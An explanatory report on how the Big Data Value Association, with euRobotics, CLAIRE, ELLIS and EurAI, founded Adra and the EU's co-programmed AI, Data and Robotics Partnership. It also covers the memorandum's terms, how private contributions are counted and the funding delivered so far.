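# The Big Data Value Association's role in founding Adra and the European AI, Data and Robotics Partnership

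## What are the BDVA, Adra and the AI, Data and Robotics Partnership?

The Big Data Value Association (BDVA) is a non-profit association in Brussels for companies, research organisations and public bodies that work with data and artificial intelligence. In 2021, it and four other European associations founded the AI, Data and Robotics Association (Adra) to work with the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union. Adra and the Commission have an agreement, the European Partnership on AI, Data and Robotics (the Partnership), to plan EU-funded research in these fields together. Each has promised to contribute money or work to it.

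BDVA and Adra are associations that companies and universities can join, while the Partnership is an arrangement between Adra, its "private side", and the Commission, its public side. Adra's *About Us* dates the association's founding to 21 May 2021 and the Partnership's launch to 23 June, when Adra signed a memorandum of understanding with the Commission.

Even organisations close to BDVA, Adra and the Partnership confuse them. CSC, Finland's national computing centre for science and a BDVA member since 2016, uses Adra's name for the Partnership, calling it the "AI, Data and Robotics Partnership (ADRA)". SPRINT Robotics (2025), an industry group that signed a separate memorandum with Adra, described Adra as "commissioned by the European Union", although five non-governmental associations set it up. BDVA's secretary general, García Robles (2021), in *How can stakeholders engage with national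 AI strategies and support the development*, presented BDVA as a founding member of the Partnership. Strictly, BDVA is a founder of Adra, and Adra signed the Partnership's memorandum. The similarly named Adra-e is an EU-funded project that started in July 2022 to support the Partnership and Adra's activities.

### How an EU research partnership works

Horizon Europe, the EU's research and innovation programme for 2021 to 2027, funds most of its projects through open calls. The Commission publishes a work programme with topics and budgets, groups of companies, universities and institutes send in proposals, and outside experts score them. In a partnership, an association that represents a field first writes a strategic agenda on the research the field needs, and the Commission draws on it when drafting the work programme. CNRS, France's national research centre, describes these agendas as "an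 essential tool" for the Commission in preparing future calls.

The association's advice is not binding. *Types of Partnerships*, from the EU-funded partnership support platform ERA-LEARN, notes that the work programmes go through comitology, the procedure in which committees of member-state representatives examine the Commission's drafts. An association can therefore influence what the EU funds, but it does not choose who gets the money, and its members compete for grants with everyone else.

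EU officials call this model a co-programmed partnership. According to the European Commission's *What are European Partnerships?*, the Commission signs a memorandum of understanding with industry associations and spends the EU's share through Horizon Europe calls, while the partners make matching contributions "under their responsibility". *Co-programmed European Partnerships*, a guide from Luxembourg's innovation agency, Luxinnovation, adds that the agreement sets objectives, performance indicators and reporting, and that the partners' share can be financial or in kind. In-kind contributions are work or equipment valued in euros, so the sum that private partners commit is not necessarily the sum that changes hands. At an event in December 2021, Adra (2021) put the commitments to the AI, Data and Robotics Partnership at up to €1.3 billion from each side. The memorandum is not legally binding.

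Co-programmed partnerships replaced the contractual public-private partnerships (cPPPs) of Horizon 2020, the EU programme that ran from 2014 to 2020. The daily work stayed much the same. BDVA and euRobotics each had a cPPP, and their *Joint Vision Paper for an Artificial Intelligence Public Private Partnership (AI PPP)* (2019) described how they worked with the Commission "to define strategy and work programmes" on the basis of their own strategic agendas. The main change was in funding, as the newer form involves "a stronger and higher funding commitment" from partners, according to ERA-LEARN. ERA-LEARN also expected the change to make a partnership's calls easier to recognise.

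A joint undertaking is a much heavier structure. It is a separate EU body with its own staff and structures, and the Council of the EU sets it up by regulation under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Joint undertakings launch their own calls and manage their own budgets, part of which they can reserve for their members, according to CNRS. In a presentation, Williams (2022) listed the conditions for creating one: the lighter forms would not achieve the objectives, and the case needs a long-term perspective and a high degree of integration. ERA-LEARN ranks co-programmed partnerships as the simplest to prepare and run, and places institutionalised partnerships, which include joint undertakings, at the complex end.

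In practice, Adra debates research topics with the Commission but has no EU research budget to administer. The European Commission lists the AI, Data and Robotics Partnership in a portfolio that has grown to 60 partnerships of all types, including separate ones for photonics, chips, manufacturing and high-performance computing. Several of these cover technologies closely related to AI, data and robotics.

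### BDVA and its two names

Industry and researchers created BDVA in 2014 as the private side of an earlier partnership, the Big Data Value cPPP. The Commission launched the cPPP that year as a €2.5 billion investment programme, and it became operational in 2015. In *Europe must ensure that data and AI generate clear economic, societal and*, an interview for the European computing network HiPEAC, BDVA's Daniel Alonso recalled that big data became a major policy topic in Brussels around 2012 and 2013. He said BDVA also served until 2020 as the umbrella organisation for European projects on data innovation.

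Statistics Netherlands' *Big Data value for the public and private sector* (2019) gives an outside view of the association, although the statistics office was taking part in BDVA's work. It reports around 200 members, from SAP, Siemens, Orange and IBM to small firms and research organisations. BDVA's task in the cPPP was to help draw up the European research roadmap, and by March 2019 the Commission and industry were investing in more than 40 projects based on it. Membership had passed 230 by June 2021, according to García Robles, and was above 250 according to the more recent interview with Alonso.

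BDVA calls itself industry-driven, but companies were a minority of its members in March 2019. By its own breakdown, 50% of members were research organisations, 28% were small and medium-sized enterprises and 16% were large companies; the rest were public or non-profit bodies. The description could still be accurate, since a few large firms can set an association's direction. But this membership means that "industry" in BDVA's documents often includes universities and institutes.

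In their joint paper, BDVA and euRobotics reported that the Big Data Value cPPP had mobilised €1.1 billion of private investment since the end of 2014. They also reported a leverage ratio of 6.95 for 2017, meaning nearly seven euros of private investment for each euro of public funding. Both figures come from BDVA's own monitoring report, and the joint paper was written to argue for a new partnership. The investment total covers about three years, while the ratio covers only one. Neither figure measures how much of the money companies would have spent on data technology anyway.

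Besides its role in the cPPP, BDVA is a private member of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the EU body that buys supercomputers and funds research on them. Alonso described its role there as representing the AI and data perspective and the requirements of industry. BDVA has kept that membership alongside its role in Adra, so it now deals with the Commission directly in EuroHPC and through Adra in the AI, Data and Robotics Partnership.

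BDVA took a second name in 2021. HiPEAC's *Big Data Value Association* lists the association as "from 2021, DAIRO - Data, AI and Robotics aisbl", where "aisbl" is the Belgian abbreviation for an international non-profit association. By June of that year, the two names appeared together as "BDVA/DAIRO" in García Robles's slides and in a statement for Adra's launch, which Thomas Hahn signed as the association's president. In August, BDVA (2021) sent the Commission its views on the proposed AI Regulation under a letterhead with only the new name, "Data, AI and Robotics (DAIRO) aisbl", though the e-mail address below it still had the old initials.

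The reason for the name change is not entirely clear, but it seems likely that BDVA wanted a name to match its wider field. The new name repeats the three technologies in the Partnership's title, and BDVA adopted it in the year the Partnership began. In the launch press release from Adra (2021), Hahn wrote that "Data, AI and Robotics are increasingly reinforcing each other", but he was explaining why BDVA had co-founded Adra, not why it had changed its name.

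The legal suffix on the letterhead suggests that DAIRO was the registered name in 2021. It is uncertain whether it still is in 2026. The old name has returned in everyday use. EPCC (2026), the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, announced in March that one of its directors would co-lead a task force of the "Big Data Value Association" and did not mention DAIRO. StandICT.eu's *BDVA*, a profile by an EU project on technical standards, also uses only the older name, as did Alonso. The double form survives in some directories, such as the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Big Data Value Association (BVDA)*, whose title also has the initials in the wrong order.

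### The other four founding organisations

euRobotics is the founder most like BDVA. Robotics companies and researchers set it up in 2012, and it became the private side of SPARC, the Horizon 2020 cPPP for robotics. It too describes itself as industry-led, and its membership in March 2019 leaned even further towards research: 62% research organisations, 19% small and medium-sized firms, 13% large companies and 6% associated members such as regions. Its own leverage figure for SPARC was 3.6, about half of BDVA's. The association gives the two camps equal weight in its elections; PAL Robotics, a Barcelona robot maker, described a vote for eight board seats, four for industry and four for research. In 2026 the members confirmed that company's chief executive, Francesco Ferro, as president, euRobotics (2026) reported. Ferro took over from Bernd Liepert, who had launched the 2019 joint paper together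 with Hahn.

The remaining three represent research. CLAIRE, the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe, started in 2018 as a campaign by AI researchers for very large public investment. In an early outline, CLAIRE proposed a network of laboratories, regional centres of excellence and a central hub with a "Google-scale" computing centre. The hub would have visiting scientists but no permanent scientific staff, to avoid drawing talent away from the laboratories. The outline put the total cost in the same range as CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, over at least ten years, with contributions from the EU, national governments and industry. The confederation now uses the acronym CAIRNE. Adra lists CAIRNE among its founders, but *Emanuela Girardi*, Adra's profile of its president, still used the name CLAIRE in July 2025.

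ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, also dates from 2018. It is a network of scientists in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. In *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem*, Stix (2019) treated ELLIS and CLAIRE as competing designs for much the same pan-European AI laboratory. She listed both as proposals when BDVA and euRobotics already had working agreements with the Commission.

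EurAI, the European Association for Artificial Intelligence, dates from 1982 and is by far the oldest of the five. It is a federation of national AI societies, whose members are mostly academics, and it runs the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Stix classed it as an academic collaboration.

Two of the five founders, BDVA and euRobotics, had experience of running a public-private partnership and also brought in the companies. The other three brought in much of Europe's academic AI community, which neither cPPP had organised. Research organisations already made up at least half of the membership of both BDVA and euRobotics, so the distinction between industry and research founders is only approximate.

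### Adra in 2026

Adra's purpose is narrower than that of its founders. In its articles of association, Adra (2022) undertakes to work with the EU to "develop and implement a strategy and a roadmap" for research and innovation in AI, data and robotics. The articles define Europe to include the United Kingdom, the candidate countries and countries that pay into Horizon Europe under cooperation agreements, and members can add other countries by a two-thirds vote.

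Adra's home page, *Shaping innovation*, gave its size as "180+ member organisations" in July 2026. INESC-ID, a Portuguese research institute, put the figure at over 200, with a network from 27 countries, when it announced that it had joined. Neither count is dated. Adra is smaller than BDVA by either count, but its reach is wider than this suggests because its members include its five founding organisations, which have hundreds of members of their own. Adra was still the Partnership's private side in October 2026, when it held its annual forum in Porto with the Portuguese research organisation INESC TEC. About 500 people attended, according to CoordinaTEF's *AI-MATTERS at the AI, Data and Robotics Forum 2026 in Porto* (2026).

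Emanuela Girardi was Adra's president when it signed its memorandum with SPRINT Robotics in late 2025. She founded Pop AI, an Italian non-profit that explains artificial intelligence to the public, and helped to draft Italy's national AI strategy. She also sits on the advisory board of CAIRNE. Adra's *Board of Directors Nomination* invited candidates from its industry and research members, one per organisation, for a board election on 20 May 2026, so the presidency may have changed since.

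## How did the BDVA help to bring the Partnership and Adra into being?

BDVA and euRobotics started work on a joint AI partnership in 2018. They drafted the plans for about a year before the European Commission brought in three research associations, CLAIRE, ELLIS and EurAI, probably around the end of 2019. All five associations backed a formal proposal in May 2020, with BDVA's president as the main contact, and they founded Adra a year later.

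### The agreement of December 2018

euRobotics was thinking about an AI partnership by the summer of 2018. On 18 July its president, Bernd Liepert, spoke at IJCAI, a large international AI conference, under the slogan "Robotics needs AI, AI needs Robotics". In the slides, Liepert (2018) listed three next steps: to develop an AI partnership, to deliver a joint strategic roadmap and to engage with the Commission. BDVA published its own position statement that November, on data-driven AI for "European Economic Competitiveness And Societal Progress". The two associations later cited it in BDVA and euRobotics' *Joint Vision Paper for an Artificial Intelligence Public Private Partnership* (2019), next to a vision paper on AI by euRobotics.

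On 5 December 2018 the two associations signed a memorandum of understanding in Vienna, at a conference run by the Commission and the Austrian presidency of the Council of the EU. euRobotics (2018) reported that they agreed to write roadmaps and position papers together, cooperate on pilots and demonstrators, and work on technical standards. The announcement described the signing as a step "towards a European AI partnership". The Commission did not sign this memorandum, which is separate from the one it signed with Adra in 2021.

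The Commission's Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence is dated 7 December 2018, two days after the signing. According to BDVA and euRobotics' vision paper, the plan called for an "industrially led" public-private partnership on AI, which the two associations would set in motion through their existing partnerships. A question-and-answer sheet on the Commission's plans, carried by EUbusiness, described a partnership that would "build on existing partnerships in robotics and big data". According to the sheet, those two were worth €4.4 billion, including €3.2 billion from industry. The Commission expected companies to commit to "specific, high investments" in the new partnership, which was also meant to foster collaboration between industry and academia.

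In euRobotics' *Joining Forces to Boost AI adoption in Europe*, which announced their first research agenda, BDVA and euRobotics called the agenda "a response" to the Commission's December plan. But they had signed their memorandum before the plan's date, at the Commission's own conference. Most likely, the associations and the Commission had already discussed the partnership and coordinated the timing of the memorandum and the plan. The dates therefore do not suggest that the Commission simply had the idea and BDVA carried it out, or the reverse.

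### Two associations draft the plans

The vision paper followed in March 2019. Liepert and BDVA's president, Thomas Hahn, initiated it. Three of its five main editors came from BDVA: vice-president Edward Curry, secretary general Ana García Robles, and Sonja Zillner, who led the association's research agenda. The other two were David Bisset, executive director of euRobotics, and Reinhard Lafrenz, its secretary general.

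In the paper, BDVA and euRobotics committed to "jointly shaping, developing and operating" the new partnership. They also announced an interim Partnership Coordination Group, linked to both boards. The group would be responsible for the partnership's scope, handle communication with the Commission and coordinate work on a strategic agenda. It would also build "solid bridges" to EU member states and other AI communities, but the paper did not offer those communities a place in the group.

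The associations used "AI" in a very broad sense that included data, robotics and machine learning. They argued that a data association and a robotics association belonged together because AI reaches its full value when it combines information with motion. This argument left open whether they could represent AI researchers in general.

Three months later, BDVA and euRobotics released the first consultation version of the agenda, the *Strategic Research, Innovation and Deployment Agenda (SRIDA) for an AI PPP* (2019). Its chief editors were Zillner, who worked at Siemens, and Bisset, one from each association. In the foreword, Hahn and Liepert placed "industrial adoption" at the core of the document. Its five areas of work were mobilising the AI ecosystem, skills and public acceptance, innovation and market enablers, standards and regulation, and research excellence.

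The agenda opened with several pages of endorsements from executives of Philips, Siemens, SAP, KUKA and Atos, and from the heads of large research organisations. People from the three future co-founders, EurAI, CLAIRE and ELLIS, also wrote in support, but as outsiders. EurAI's president, Barry O'Sullivan, welcomed the chance "to collaborate with euRobotics and the BDVA". Morten Irgens of CLAIRE supported a partnership that would speed up the development and adoption of AI across European industries. Andrew Blake, a former director of Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge, signed as a "member of ELLIS", which does not amount to an endorsement by ELLIS.

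The two associations launched the agenda in Brussels in June. euRobotics wrote in a report that the two associations were leading the effort. At the launch, Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, DG CONNECT, spoke about the need for more public purchasing of AI. Juha Heikkilä, who led the department's robotics and AI unit, told the audience: "We need to be inclusive, it's not robotics vs AI." Hahn and Liepert closed by calling on others to take part.

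A second consultation version followed. The copy that euRobotics (2019) put online still has "June 2019" in its file name and repeats endorsements from the first version word for word.

### How CLAIRE, ELLIS and EurAI came in

In autumn 2019 CLAIRE published ten recommendations for the planned partnership. A post on the Commission's online AI forum, *AI cPPP*, directed readers to them. CLAIRE's *Important Documents* (2023) still listed them beside the joint agenda.

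In December, CLAIRE gave its supporters three reasons for getting involved. The most pointed was that the Commission had developed its proposal with "two existing PPPs that do not represent the core AI community", meaning those of BDVA and euRobotics. CLAIRE also believed that successful innovation needs strong research participation, and it noted that the planned programme was large.

The complaint about representation was partly fair. Both associations had many research members, but these had joined to work on data or robotics, and neither association had a mandate from the wider field of AI. CLAIRE, which then had 341 member groups and institutions, had a stronger claim to that mandate. But it was also competing for influence over the same programme, so it had an interest in describing the two associations as unrepresentative.

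CLAIRE has given two different dates for the Commission's invitation. According to CLAIRE's *Release of the Joint Strategic Research Innovation and Deployment Agenda* (September 2020), the Commission invited CLAIRE, ELLIS and EurAI "at the end of 2019" to join BDVA and euRobotics. But according to a June 2020 entry in CLAIRE's *Updates* (2021), the Commission invited all five organisations in May 2019.

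The later date seems more likely. BDVA and euRobotics published their agenda under their names alone in June 2019. On 18 December, CLAIRE reported that it had been asked "in the twelfth hour" to help with an internal document, a task that went to Irgens. It also wrote that it "expects to be engaged if the Commission decides to move this forward". An organisation formally invited in May is unlikely to have written that. They may still have been in informal contact in the spring, since Irgens's endorsement was ready by June.

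CLAIRE's wording in December, a year after the Coordinated Plan, also suggests that the partnership was not yet certain. BDVA and euRobotics could prepare an agenda and gather support for it, but only the Commission could decide to go ahead.

The Commission's reasons for widening the group are not entirely clear. Its 2018 plans already included collaboration between academia and industry, and Heikkilä had argued for inclusiveness before the invitation. The Commission was also paying more attention to AI research by then. Its executive vice-president, Margrethe Vestager, asked for a briefing on CLAIRE in November 2019, according to CLAIRE, and in March 2020 the Commission chose five projects for €50 million of funding to connect Europe's AI research centres. Ufuk Avrupa's *Artificial Intelligence, Data and Robotics*, a Turkish page on the Partnership, describes it as building on the two earlier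 partnerships and on investment in the AI community around EurAI, CLAIRE and ELLIS. The Commission may therefore have wanted to connect the new research networks with the older industry partnerships, but this is an inference from the timing, and CLAIRE's own lobbying may have mattered as much.

The newcomers were divided when they arrived. Between July and September 2019, CLAIRE and ELLIS had tried and failed to agree on joint bids for the same research-network funding. By CLAIRE's account, they disagreed over which institution would coordinate and how much to emphasise "human-centred, trustworthy AI". ELLIS then proposed to run one part of CLAIRE's project, CLAIRE accepted, and five days later ELLIS withdrew the offer. ELLIS later explained that its plan had depended on similar arrangements with other projects, which it had not secured. CLAIRE wrote this history, although it sent a shorter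 version to ELLIS's board.

BDVA had better relations with CLAIRE at this point. BDVA, along with euRobotics and EurAI, wrote a letter supporting CLAIRE's bid to coordinate the new research networks. BDVA and CLAIRE were therefore cooperating on one EU programme while CLAIRE questioned whether BDVA could represent AI in another.

### From the proposal to the signing

By 4 May 2020 the five associations had a common proposal, *AI, Data and Robotics Partnership* (2020), which is now on Adra's website. This version, numbered 2.2 and labelled "Second Submission", names Thomas Hahn, president of BDVA, under "Lead entity (main contact)". It lists BDVA, euRobotics, ELLIS, EurAI and CLAIRE as "jointly supporting" the Partnership.

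The five then rewrote the strategic agenda (SRIDA). CLAIRE worked mainly on the "Deep Dive" section about artificial intelligence, the subject on which it had found the earlier group lacking. The public consultation ran only from mid-August to early September 2020, which left little time for substantial changes. The five presented the new agenda on 22 September at the EU's Research and Innovation Days.

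The three research associations also continued to act on their own. In September 2020 CLAIRE, ELLIS and EurAI sent the European Parliament and the European Council an open letter opposing cuts to the research budget and asking for the quick adoption of Horizon Europe. BDVA and euRobotics did not sign it, although a smaller Horizon Europe would have affected them too.

CLAIRE expected the Commission to sign the partnership agreement at the end of 2020 or early in 2021, but the signing took until the summer. The late adoption of Horizon Europe may explain part of the delay, and the five also needed a legal body to sign for them. They founded Adra on 21 May 2021 and elected Irgens as a vice-president. Adra and the Commission signed their memorandum on 23 June. Most of the work on what the Partnership should do was finished before Adra could take part.

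### What the wider group changed

The clearest change is in the Partnership's vision statement. In March 2019, BDVA and euRobotics wanted to "boost European industrial competitiveness and lead the world in developing and deploying" trustworthy AI, and they repeated the sentence in their June agenda. Adra's *European Commission and the AI, Data and Robotics Association sign partnership* (2021) dropped the word "industrial". The aim was now to "boost European competitiveness, societal wellbeing and environmental aspects", and for Europe to lead in "researching, developing and deploying".

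The new sentence is clearly an edited version of the old one, with much the same structure. The 2019 documents also described the partnership as a "focal point" for AI, data and robotics, and the 2021 press release kept that phrase. The research associations therefore broadened a text that BDVA and euRobotics had written.

Not every addition came from the newcomers. The 2019 vision paper already had a section on society, which covered public trust and skills, and it mentioned the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. BDVA had put "Societal Progress" in the title of its 2018 position statement. The Commission also influenced the 2020 proposal, which answers a set list of questions and refers to the Commission's white paper on AI and its data strategy, both published that February. The societal subjects gained priority in the proposal, moving from the body of the paper into the statement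 of what the Partnership was for.

The addition of "researching" is easier to connect to CLAIRE, ELLIS and EurAI. The 2019 documents supported research mainly because it could lead to products. They aimed to strengthen the path from research to the market, and referred to academic excellence "grounded by industrial relevance". The 2020 proposal covers the whole path from "early-stage research" to technology for particular applications. It also proposes that real-world questions should feed back into research, so that laboratories would gain from the Partnership as well as supply it.

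The scope also changed. BDVA and euRobotics had called their project the "AI PPP" and treated data and robotics as parts of AI. The May 2020 proposal named the three fields separately and promised to cover "All of AI", "All of Data" and "All of Robotics". CLAIRE was then campaigning for excellence "across all of AI", so the phrase could well have come from CLAIRE. A footnote explains that AI has "multiple competing paradigms", such as symbolic methods and learning, and that the Partnership includes all of them. This mattered to a group that now included both ELLIS, a network of machine learning scientists, and two associations for AI as a whole.

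The separate names also protected BDVA and euRobotics. With three AI associations in the group, a partnership only about "AI" could have left data and robotics as minor topics. BDVA and euRobotics also kept control of how the Partnership defined their fields. The proposal refers readers to BDVA's research agenda for the scope of data, and to the roadmap of SPARC, euRobotics' earlier partnership, for robotics. Its definition of AI comes from the Commission's High-Level Expert Group, not from any of the three AI associations.

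Judged by the reasons it gave in December 2019, CLAIRE got much of what it wanted. The core AI community had joined, and research had a place in the vision and the scope. But the president of BDVA was still the main contact, and industrial uptake was still a central purpose. The first problem listed in the proposal was the fragmentation of European research in the three fields, which made it harder to turn results into products.

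### Who can claim the credit?

The best evidence for BDVA's role is that the 2020 proposal names it as lead entity. This shows that BDVA's president, Hahn, spoke for the five associations on the application, and that the other four accepted this or at least did not block it. Hahn was the Commission's main contact, which was probably useful because the main contact usually hears about objections and deadlines first.

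The form explains "lead entity" as "main contact" and uses the same term for the Commission's side, where it lists two units of the digital department. The title therefore does not show that BDVA wrote most of the proposal or could overrule the others. BDVA was an obvious choice for the role because it already ran a partnership with the Commission and had worked on this one from the start, but both were also true of euRobotics.

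The evidence supports joint credit for BDVA and euRobotics in 2018 and 2019. The presidents of both associations initiated the vision paper, both boards contributed to it, and each association supplied one chief editor of the agenda. BDVA had three of the five main editors of the vision paper, which is a slight advantage at most. Liepert's slides show that euRobotics was planning an AI partnership months before the Vienna memorandum, so it did not simply follow BDVA.

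These documents come from the two associations themselves, but CLAIRE, which had no reason to exaggerate their role, confirms the main point. In 2019 it complained that the Commission had developed the proposal with the two older partnerships, and in 2020 it wrote that the Commission had invited it to "join" BDVA and euRobotics.

In its entry on the signing in June 2021, CLAIRE wrote that it had been important in negotiating Adra's creation and would keep "a leading role" there. Irgens's election supports the second claim, since the other founders had to accept a CLAIRE co-founder as vice-president. The first is plausible, as Irgens had led CLAIRE's work on the partnership since 2019, but CLAIRE did not say which terms it had negotiated. The same entry lists the three AI associations as Adra's founders, "together with" BDVA and euRobotics, in a sentence that does not show that the last two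 had started the project.

euRobotics makes a more modest claim in euRobotics' *AI and Robotics*, a joint announcement with CLAIRE, where it appears as a "Founding Member of Adra". All five associations can say the same. BDVA and euRobotics can add that they wrote the first agenda, but they were writing for a Commission that had its own plans for AI and chose who else would join.

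## What did Adra and the Commission promise each other, and what has been delivered?

The European Commission and Adra each plan to put up to €1.3 billion into the Partnership, but neither is legally required to. The Commission has paid for research projects through open calls, and Adra has advised it on the topics of those calls. It is much less clear how much Adra's members have contributed, because neither side seems to have published a total in euros.

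### The terms of the agreement

The terms are in the European Commission's *Memorandum of Understanding for the Co-programmed European Partnership*, which the two sides signed in June 2021. The copy on Adra's website still has blanks for the date and signatures. In the memorandum, each side only "envisages" its financial contribution, and the private side has until 2030 to make its share.

The private contributions should also "at least match the Union contribution", so Adra's target depends on what the Commission spends. If the Commission spent only €1 billion, Adra's members could meet their commitment with the same amount. In its press release on the signing, Adra left out the "up to" and announced that the two sides would "jointly invest" €2.6 billion.

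Adra's main benefit is influence over the topics of Horizon Europe calls. The Commission promises to consult Adra regularly while preparing the work programmes and to "duly take into account" its advice, but neither the Commission nor the committee of member states has to follow that advice.

The Commission and the private side steer the Partnership through a Partnership Board, which they co-chair. Small firms should be adequately represented on it, and its members should be balanced by gender and geography. The board approves the private side's annual plan of additional activities. It also discusses which call topics should have lower funding rates, which affects how much private money counts. An advisory committee of outside experts is apparently optional: according to one paragraph it "will advise" the board, but according to the next the partners "may form" one.

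Adra's members help shape the calls they then apply for, so the memorandum requires Adra to be open in several ways. Adra has to consult non-members and national governments on priorities, keep its membership open and publish the board's decisions. Where possible, it should also let non-members take part in its additional activities. The board may adopt rules on conflicts of interest but is not required to.

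If the private side contributes too little, the remedy is weak. The board can first recommend changes to the private side. If these fail, it can recommend that the Commission reduce its own contribution to match. Adra's representatives sit on the board, so they would have to help recommend a cut in funding for their own field. A cut would also hurt applicants who had never joined Adra and had no part in the shortfall.

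The Commission has until the end of 2027 to launch the Partnership's last calls. The Partnership ends on 31 December 2030, which leaves three years to finish the remaining work. Either side can send a registered letter announcing that it wants to leave earlier and giving its reasons.

### How Adra counts private money

Adra does not collect €1.3 billion from its members. It adds up their in-kind contributions, which come in two forms.

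The partners calculate the simpler form by subtracting the EU grant from a participant's eligible costs, which are the costs that Horizon Europe's rules allow it to charge to the project. The result depends on the funding rate. In innovation actions, which bring technology closer to the market, the EU normally pays companies up to 70% of their costs and non-profit organisations up to 100%. In research and innovation actions, which are usually further from the market, it can pay everyone up to 100%.

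The table shows what this means for participants that each have €1 million in eligible costs and receive the maximum rate.

| Participant | Type of project | EU grant | Counts towards Adra's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company in Adra | Innovation action | €700,000 | €300,000 |
| Company in Adra | Research and innovation action | €1,000,000 | €0 |
| University in Adra | Either type | €1,000,000 | €0 |
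| Company with no link to Adra | Innovation action | €700,000 | €0 |

The university may do as much work as the company, but its work adds nothing to this part of the total. The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025) reports the same difference across the whole programme. For each euro from the EU, companies had added about €0.50 of their own money, small and medium-sized firms €0.36, and universities €0.03.

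Projects alone are unlikely to produce the promised match. If the Commission gave the whole €1.3 billion to companies in Adra, all for innovation actions funded at 70% of costs, the companies would contribute about €557 million, less than half of the target. A full match through projects would require the EU to pay only 50% of costs on average. The memorandum allows lower rates for some topics, but these would probably put off small firms.

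Most of the money therefore has to come from the second form, called "additional activities" in the memorandum. The EU does not fund these activities, but they support the Partnership's strategic agenda (SRIDA). They include training, work on standards, public information and demonstrations of new technology. Universities can contribute here too. Members can count things they would have done anyway, such as a company's existing training courses, as long as these fit the agenda and the board has approved them in the annual plan.

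Spending on factories, distribution and other commercial operations does not count towards the €1.3 billion. The private side can report it separately as "leverage", a broader measure of the investment that follows from public funding.

These rules make Adra dependent on companies, and therefore on BDVA and euRobotics, the two founders that organise them. The academic members of the other three founders can contribute almost nothing through projects, so a company that joins adds more to Adra's accounts than a university with the same research budget.

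### Do BDVA members outside Adra count?

Only contributions from Adra's members and their "affiliated entities" count towards the target. The private side can report money from other project participants only as leverage. Contributions from a company that belongs to BDVA but not to Adra therefore count towards the target only if the company is an affiliated entity.

Under article 4.6.3 of its *Articles of Association*, Adra may count the members of any Strategic Member as "Affiliates of the Association" when it reports to the Commission, if those members agree in writing. Strategic Member is the membership class of the five founding organisations, including BDVA. The article could therefore add many of BDVA's companies to Adra's total without requiring them to join Adra.

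The memorandum defines an affiliate more narrowly, as an entity whose link with the participant, "in particular a legal or capital link", goes beyond a single project. A parent company and its subsidiary clearly have such a link, but it is less clear whether membership of an association counts as one. In Adra's favour, BDVA is a member of Adra, a company's membership of BDVA is a lasting legal relationship, and the words "in particular" leave room for other links. But a company that pays BDVA an annual fee does not control BDVA or belong to the same business group. If membership were enough, Adra could count a large part of the European field through its founders.

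Adra's reading is defensible, but Adra cannot use its own articles to settle whether members of the founding organisations qualify, because the Commission specifies the method for reporting contributions. The Commission does not appear to have taken a public position on the question.

Outsiders cannot easily check how Adra applies the rule, because the memorandum allows the partners to keep an anonymised record of who contributed what and to report only the total. According to ERA-LEARN's *Interim Evaluation of Horizon Europe*, a summary of the Commission's findings, co-programmed partnerships should publish full lists of their members so that others can assess their contributions independently. To make that possible for Adra, the list would also have to name the affiliates that had agreed to be counted.

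### Larger ambitions for private investment

Before they signed anything, the five associations wrote in their 2020 proposal, which is on Adra's website, that the Commission expected the Partnership to help Europe reach €20 billion a year in public and private investment. The €2.6 billion in the memorandum comes to about €260 million a year over ten years, or 1.3% of the €20 billion.

The €20 billion was an ambition for European investment as a whole, while the €2.6 billion covers only what the two sides would put into the Partnership. The private side agreed only to match the EU's money one to one, so the proposal relied heavily on investment that no one had promised.

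A later target is more ambitious than the memorandum's. *Performance of European Partnerships* (2024), the European Commission's monitoring report on all such partnerships, lists a target "leverage factor" for the Partnership of 1.5 in 2025 and 3 in 2027. The Partnership's entry does not explain how the factor is calculated. The factor probably includes some of the wider investment that does not count towards Adra's €1.3 billion, so a factor of 3 would not necessarily mean that Adra's members had contributed three times the EU's share.

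### What the partners measure

The memorandum also contains several pages of performance indicators, some of them fairly concrete. After two years, about 10% of projects should run experiments close to the market, rising to 25% after five years and 40% after eight. Half of the projects should produce at least one publication. The share that contributes to international standards should rise from about 5% to 25%.

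Other indicators have little to do with the objective they are meant to measure. The indicator for strengthening European science in "human-centred / trustworthy AI, Data and Robotics" is how often scientific papers use vocabulary related to trustworthiness and human-centred technology. Researchers can use these words without making a system any safer, and they have a reason to do so when the same words appear in funding calls. The indicator for making the benefits of AI "accessible to everyone everywhere" is the level of media coverage. Both indicators come from an indicative list that the partners planned to shorten later.

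The Partnership's calls can be more demanding than its indicators. In CORDIS's *Explainable and Robust AI (AI Data and Robotics Partnership) (RIA)*, the Commission asked for AI systems that work reliably in real conditions, recognise when those conditions no longer hold, and explain their conclusions in a way users find meaningful. The Commission was partly responding to generative AI, whose outputs existing methods usually could not explain. Applicants could choose their method, from fine-tuning large models to combining machine learning with symbolic reasoning. They had to plan benchmarks and other measures of progress, and to share results through public platforms.

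A benchmark is better evidence of trustworthy AI than a word count because a system can fail a benchmark. But the call was for research and innovation actions, and at the standard funding rate for these, even the companies in the projects would add nothing to Adra's target through their project costs.

### Projects and money so far

The Commission has clearly delivered calls and projects. *New Projects in AI, Data and Robotics* (2024), a Commission catalogue of funded projects, lists 13 projects from three of the Partnership's topics. Nine came from two research and innovation topics, on efficient AI and on managing complex data. The other four, DATAMITE, FAME, PISTIS and UPCAST, came from an innovation topic on trading and exchanging data, which is close to BDVA's original field. This is only a sample, but participants in more than two-thirds of these projects don't have to contribute any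 money under the standard funding rate.

The main published totals combine all the co-programmed partnerships. In annexes to the interim evaluation, the European Commission counted 589 grants from 11 partnerships by January 2025. The EU had awarded €4.0 billion towards total project costs of €4.6 billion. According to ERA-LEARN, there were 635 grants worth €4.3 billion by the end of 2025.

By the January 2025 totals, participants paid about €0.6 billion, or €0.15 for each euro from the EU. The Commission reported an average of €0.62 for European partnerships of all types, but joint undertakings raised that average with €0.80, so it is a poor guide to what Adra's members contribute.

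If the AI, Data and Robotics Partnership performed like the average co-programmed partnership, €1.3 billion of EU money would bring in roughly €200 million through projects. This estimate is probably too high, since it includes participants with no link to Adra. Adra's members would have to provide the other €1.1 billion through additional activities, or about €110 million a year over ten years.

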